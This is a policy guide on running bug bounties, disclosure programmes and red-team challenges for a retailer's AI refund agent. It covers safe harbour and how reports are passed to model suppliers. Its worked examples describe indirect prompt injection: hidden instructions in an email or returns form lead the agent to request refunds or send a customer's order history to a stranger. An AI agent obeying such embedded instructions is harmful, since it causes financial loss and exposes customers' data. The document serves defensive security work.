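Researchers can't tell from the retailer's existing security bounty whether an insult from the agent counts as a flaw, or how much they would be paid for reporting an improper refund. To add the agent, the retailer needs a new scope, a severity table and a reward table. HackerOne suggests listing every AI component, including the software that processes uploaded files and any other software the agent can reach. It also suggests naming exclusions, such as harmless hallucinations.

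HackerOne's sample severity table is a useful start, but the retailer shouldn't copy it unchanged. It lists a leak of the assistant's hidden instructions as a high-severity flaw worth $5,000, and also as a low-severity one worth $500 if the leaked text isn't sensitive. Researchers will argue for the higher figure. The retailer can avoid the argument by keeping secrets out of the instructions and paying the lower rate for all such leaks. The table also has no entry for improper refunds, so the retailer has to decide how the reward should rise with the amount a thief could take.

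After a pentest, the retailer needs to record the findings so that it doesn't pay again for the same flaws. If the consultancy found ten flaws and bounty researchers then reported four of them at $2,000 each, the retailer would spend $8,000 on flaws it already knew about. HackerOne's *Import Vulnerabilities and Reports* recommends loading pentest results into the bounty platform, with enough detail to reproduce each flaw, so that triagers can recognise duplicates. Intigriti, another bounty platform, also asks customers for a list of known flaws.

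Entries about an AI system need careful wording. An entry such as "The agent obeys hidden instructions" is so broad that the retailer could use it to reject almost any report of indirect prompt injection. A fairer entry gives the attack's route, result and success rate. If the pentesters' email won a refund in 3 of 20 tries and a researcher's version wins one in 18 of 20, the researcher has shown that the flaw is much worse than the retailer thought, and should receive some payment.

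Entries should also expire. If the retailer hasn't repaired a flaw within, say, 90 days, it should pay the next person who reports it. Otherwise, the retailer can use the list as an excuse to leave flaws open. A report showing that a repair has failed should count as a new flaw.

Researchers have to trust a programme's list of known issues without seeing it. Bugcrowd's *Enabling and Sharing Known Issues* describes a setting, off by default, that shows them the number and type of known issues for each target. Bugcrowd says this reduces duplicates and makes a programme more attractive. A count is less helpful for a language model, because a researcher who learns that three prompt injections are known still knows little about the hundreds that might remain. The retailer could add a short description of each known issue once it has blocked the harm.

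A challenge needs rules for reports that arrive through the ordinary channel while it is running. Suppose a customer uses the VDP to report a flaw in the live agent that contestants are still trying to find in the test copy. The retailer should repair the live agent immediately but leave the copy alone to keep the contest fair. It should also decide who was first by date of arrival, regardless of channel. Otherwise it could reject the customer's report as a duplicate of a contest entry that came in two days later.

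Contestants may also compare the two payouts. If the bounty pays more than the prize, some will hold a finding back until the contest closes, and others will submit it twice. The retailer can discourage both by paying once per flaw, at the higher of the two rates.

People will keep finding attacks after the contest ends, and the bounty should accept them at the usual reward. If the bounty doesn't cover the agent yet, the retailer can record the date of each report through the VDP and pay once the bounty covers the agent. Anthropic moved participants in its 2025 round to a continuing programme, and OpenAI later did the same with its biology researchers. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people have only seen on social media or public forums. The retailer's VDP should likewise accept a tip from a shopper who saw a refund trick on a bargain-hunting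 site but never tried it.

### One form, two teams

OpenAI runs separate bounties for safety and security, and the two teams may pass a report between them depending on its scope and who owns the problem. Researchers need this help because the categories can overlap. The safety programme covers ways to evade an account ban and the security programme covers ways to use features without permission, so a method that lets a banned user back in arguably falls under both.

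A separate address for safety reports is of little use if nobody is responsible for answering it. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model issues from its bounty and asks people to email them to its safety address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper emailed that address in October 2025 with evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced clear guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

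*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report.

The retailer should therefore have one public form and sort the reports itself. Security staff can handle reports about data, permissions and money, and customer service can handle reports about insults and false promises. A named person should settle doubtful cases within a couple of days. A report should keep its original date and reference number when it moves, so that a researcher doesn't lose a reward while two departments decide who should handle it.

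Safety reports are usually best judged by someone who knows the subject, rather than by a security triager. A returns manager will know whether the agent has invented a returns policy, and a lawyer may need to decide whether a reply was discriminatory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI developers grade jailbreaks against rubrics outsiders can't see, and that developers have a reason to play down what is found. They propose publishing the rubric and letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include those cases in published statistics. This process is sensible for a developer judging a weapons jailbreak. It is more than a retailer needs for a rude chatbot reply, where a second manager could hear appeals instead.

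The retailer must also decide which reward applies when a report fits both reward tables. For example, using hidden instructions in an email to obtain a refund is both a prompt injection and an unauthorised payment. The difference could be large at OpenAI, where the top reward for security is many times the top reward for safety. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how rerouting a report affects the reward. The retailer could pay once, from whichever table gives more. It would spend a little extra, but researchers would have no reason to disguise one kind of flaw as the other.

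### When a researcher may publish

Thirty days is a reasonable wait before publishing a flaw the retailer has repaired. The rules also need a limit for flaws that are never repaired, or the retailer could keep a researcher silent by doing nothing. In conventional security research the agreed period is usually 90 days from the report, so the retailer could allow publication 30 days after the repair or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first. A repair on day 80 would then give customers only ten days' protection before publication, so the retailer could ask for more time in such cases. The same rule should apply to the bounty, the VDP and the challenge, because otherwise what researchers could say would depend on which channel they chose.

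Anthropic has shown that a programme for reporting jailbreaks can work without requiring complete secrecy. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's unpaid programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Reporters may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The company's biology bounty has far stricter terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government rather than to the severity of the risk, although delaying publication also reduces the danger less for a working method of eliciting biological information than for a cyber jailbreak.

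### Telling the model's supplier

The retailer didn't build its model, so it can't fix everything people report. Refund software that pays without checking whether goods were returned is the retailer's problem alone. But if the model follows instructions hidden in an email, other companies that rent the same model probably have the problem too. The retailer can often tell which kind of problem it has by repeating the attack on the model without the retailer's own prompt and tools. If the attack still works, the retailer should tell the supplier.

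The retailer should normally make that report itself. A customer who tricks the agent may not know whose model it runs on, while the retailer has the logs, the exact version and a contract with the supplier. But the retailer can put the researcher at risk by passing on too much information. GitHub's bounty programme handles this well. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected company, it tells the researcher and gets the company's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

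The supplier may not want the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Meta, Google and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and that Google's feedback buttons give users no way to describe a method or check what happened to their report. A retailer has more leverage than a lone researcher because it can insist on a named contact before signing the supply contract. The retailer should avoid reporting through a supplier's confidential bounty, since the terms might prevent it from warning a second supplier.

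Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers. *Policy Pulse* calls universal jailbreaks a coordination problem. In conventional security, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such problems since 1988. It takes reports of software flaws, brings the affected companies together and arranges a common publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, which would also grade them and pay rewards from a fund the developers supply.

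### FLARE-AI and the standard report

FLARE-AI, an open-source form released in July 2026, lets someone describe a flaw once and send the report to several organisations. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built it because existing systems require such different information. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, and the form from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous.

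The reporter first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence is illegal in many places. The other two answers determine which questions follow. At the end the reporter can download the report and do nothing more, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

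Only six fields are compulsory, because researchers told the team that long forms would put them off. Companies that receive reports wanted much more detail, so the form makes most of it optional. Here is how a report on the hidden email might look:

| Part of the report | Example | In FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | An email address, or a pseudonym | Required |
| System | The retailer's customer-service agent, with the model and version if known | Required |
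| Type of flaw | Someone could exploit it; no known harm yet | Required |
| Description | An instruction in an email made the agent refund an order; it should have ignored the instruction | Required |
| Impact | Financial loss to the retailer | Required |
| Date and time | When the refund happened | Required |
| Conversation ID | Lets staff find the exchange in the logs | Optional |
| Steps and success rate | The email used, and 6 refunds in 20 tries | Optional |
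| Evidence | A screenshot with other customers' details removed | Optional |
| Publication plans | Intends to publish in 90 days | Optional |

The retailer should make the conversation ID compulsory on its own form. The publication plan deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an attack that someone intends to post tomorrow needs repair sooner. Recipients told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need the plan to decide what to repair first, yet only Google and the CERT Coordination Center ask for it.

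Developers also need to know how the person reached the model, because the same model can behave differently on a chat website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. A shopper who reports a problem to a retailer can't supply this, so the retailer should add the missing details and remove any customers' data before forwarding the report.

It isn't yet clear how much FLARE-AI will help. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Some recipients have agreed to connect their systems to it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it depends on developers choosing to take part. It could also send worthless reports to more people. At the triage cost of $120 a report assumed earlier, one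 worthless report sent to ten recipients would waste $1,200 of their time.

### Safe harbour and its gaps

The retailer's old VDP probably promises not to sue people who test the website in good faith. Someone who gets the agent to produce an insult hasn't found a security flaw in the usual sense and may have broken the website's terms of use, so the promise might not protect them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that several leading AI companies offered a safe harbour, but it generally covered conventional security research and not jailbreaks or harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

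An account ban is often a more immediate threat than a lawsuit. The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The evidence comes partly from informal discussions among researchers who had chosen to do this work, so it can't show how often suspensions happen or how many people avoided such research for fear of being suspended.

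Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for companies, one legal and one technical. A company making the legal commitment would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under US anti-hacking law, not claim that they illegally bypassed its technical protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. A company making the technical commitment would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

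One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Under the paper's proposal, protection depends on what a person did, which a court can judge afterwards, so someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would get none. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for bans, because a company may have to act during an attack, when a researcher and a criminal look alike in the logs. To address this, the paper suggests that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers and give them traceable access, or that the company could suspend first and hear a fair appeal later.

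The retailer can solve the problem more easily by issuing test accounts. It should still protect people who use their own accounts, since a customer who reports a flaw could otherwise lose years of order history and loyalty points.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the proposal described the safe harbour's limits as unclear. Progress elsewhere was slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

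Later that year Longpre, Klyman and others published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. FLARE-AI draws on the paper in accepting reports of any flaw, whether in security or safety. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind a safe harbour for AI research that it launched in January 2026.

Companies that adopt HackerOne's text agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim against them (HackerOne, 2026). They can't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection afterwards. The announcement named no adopters, so it is hard to judge how many companies have adopted the text.

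A retailer that uses HackerOne has to switch on the AI safe harbour itself, which is easy to miss because new programmes get the older safe harbour for security research automatically. The retailer must also add the agent to the programme's scope, since switching on the safe harbour doesn't do this. HackerOne suggests that a clear authorisation may help the company distinguish a tester's access to personal data from a reportable breach under some privacy laws, but the retailer should ask its own lawyer about that.

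HackerOne's announcement doesn't include a promise about account bans, so the retailer should write one. Two other gaps are harder to close because they involve people the retailer doesn't control.

A company can give up its own right to sue a researcher, but it can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that that policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

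Third-party systems are the other gap. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and the retailer rents its model. OpenAI's safety bounty has a similar gap because researchers who test an agent's connections to outside tools must follow the terms of whoever runs those tools. The retailer should list the outside services that testers may touch and provide stand-ins for the rest.

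The retailer is also at risk, because the supplier sees the contestants' attacks as traffic from the retailer's account and might suspend it for abuse during the Christmas rush. The retailer should get the supplier's written permission before any testing starts and run the test copy on a separate account.

### A sequence for the refund agent

A retailer that wants to launch its agent in the second week of November would need to start in late August. The timetable below is invented and includes time for repairs, which are easy to forget when booking testers.

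| Week | Work on the agent | Change to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Build the test copy and get the supplier's permission | The VDP names the agent, and the AI safe harbour takes effect |
| 4–5 | Pentest | None |
| 6–7 | Repair and retest | Pentest findings go on the known-issues list |
| 8–9 | Private challenge on the repaired copy | Rules for overlapping and late reports take effect |
| 10–11 | Grade entries, repair, rerun the pentest scripts | Challenge findings go on the list |
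| 12 | Release | Customers can report flaws in the live agent through the VDP |
| 14 | Watch the logs and adjust | Invited researchers can earn bounties on the agent |
| After Christmas | Normal operation | The bounty on the agent opens to everyone |

The pentest comes first because the consultancy's fee is fixed however many flaws it finds. If the challenge came first, much of the prize money would go to contestants for flaws that a consultant would have found quickly. The bounty comes last because the retailer pays for each finding and can't predict how many there will be. Starting with invited researchers limits the number of reports during the busiest weeks of the year.

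Suppose the pentesters' hidden email gets a refund in 6 of 20 tries. The retailer makes the refund software check for returned goods. In the retest no refunds are paid, but the agent still requests one in about the same number of tries. The known-issues list therefore needs two entries. The retailer can close the entry for improper payments, but it has to leave open the entry for the agent following the email's instructions, and it reports that problem to the supplier.

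During the challenge, a contestant uses another hidden instruction to make the agent send a customer's order history to a stranger. The check for returned goods doesn't prevent this, so the attack counts as a new finding and wins a prize. The retailer then changes the agent so that it can email only the address on the customer's account.

In week 14 an invited researcher uses a returns form to get a hidden refund request past the agent, but the software blocks the refund. The report is a duplicate if the open entry covers every kind of customer message. If the entry covers only emails, the researcher has a fair claim to a small reward for showing that the problem also affects returns forms.

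In December a customer reports through the VDP that the agent promised her 90 days to return a coat, when the policy allows 30. The VDP doesn't pay, but the bounty programme would have paid an invited researcher for the same report. The retailer should pay her too, since she had no way to join that programme. On HackerOne, it can add the report to the bounty programme on her behalf and invite her to claim it.

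### When another order is better

If the agent is already live, the retailer should update the VDP and safe harbour that week, because customers are already finding flaws. It should still begin the paid work with a pentest, and it could lower the agent's refund limit until the repairs are done.

A pentest should come last if its main purpose is to satisfy an auditor or a large customer. The challenge will lead to repairs, so a pentest report written before them would describe an outdated version of the agent. In the timetable above, the retailer could run the challenge first and move the pentest to weeks 8 and 9, though some prizes would then go to flaws that are easy to find. If it can afford to, it could keep the original order and pay the consultancy for a few more days of work before release.

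A company may also want to start with a challenge when it doesn't know what to test for, because a larger and more varied group is more likely to think of an attack nobody had listed. Pentesters can then turn the best ideas into repeatable tests. Anthropic put its timed rounds first for a different reason, which was that a broad list of software tests would not have shown whether its unreleased safeguards could withstand universal jailbreaks.

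If the agent changes every week, results from a two-week contest will soon be out of date. The retailer could go straight from the pentest to an invited bounty and save the challenge for a new model or an important new tool. Rice and colleagues report that a few of HackerOne's customers chose AI red teaming with no end date, and say this works well alongside an existing bounty.

The retailer should postpone the bounty if nobody has time to read the reports. An unanswered bounty report is worse than an unanswered VDP report, because the researcher is waiting for money as well as a reply. Until the retailer has the staff, it can leave the agent out of the bounty's scope and keep taking reports through the VDP.
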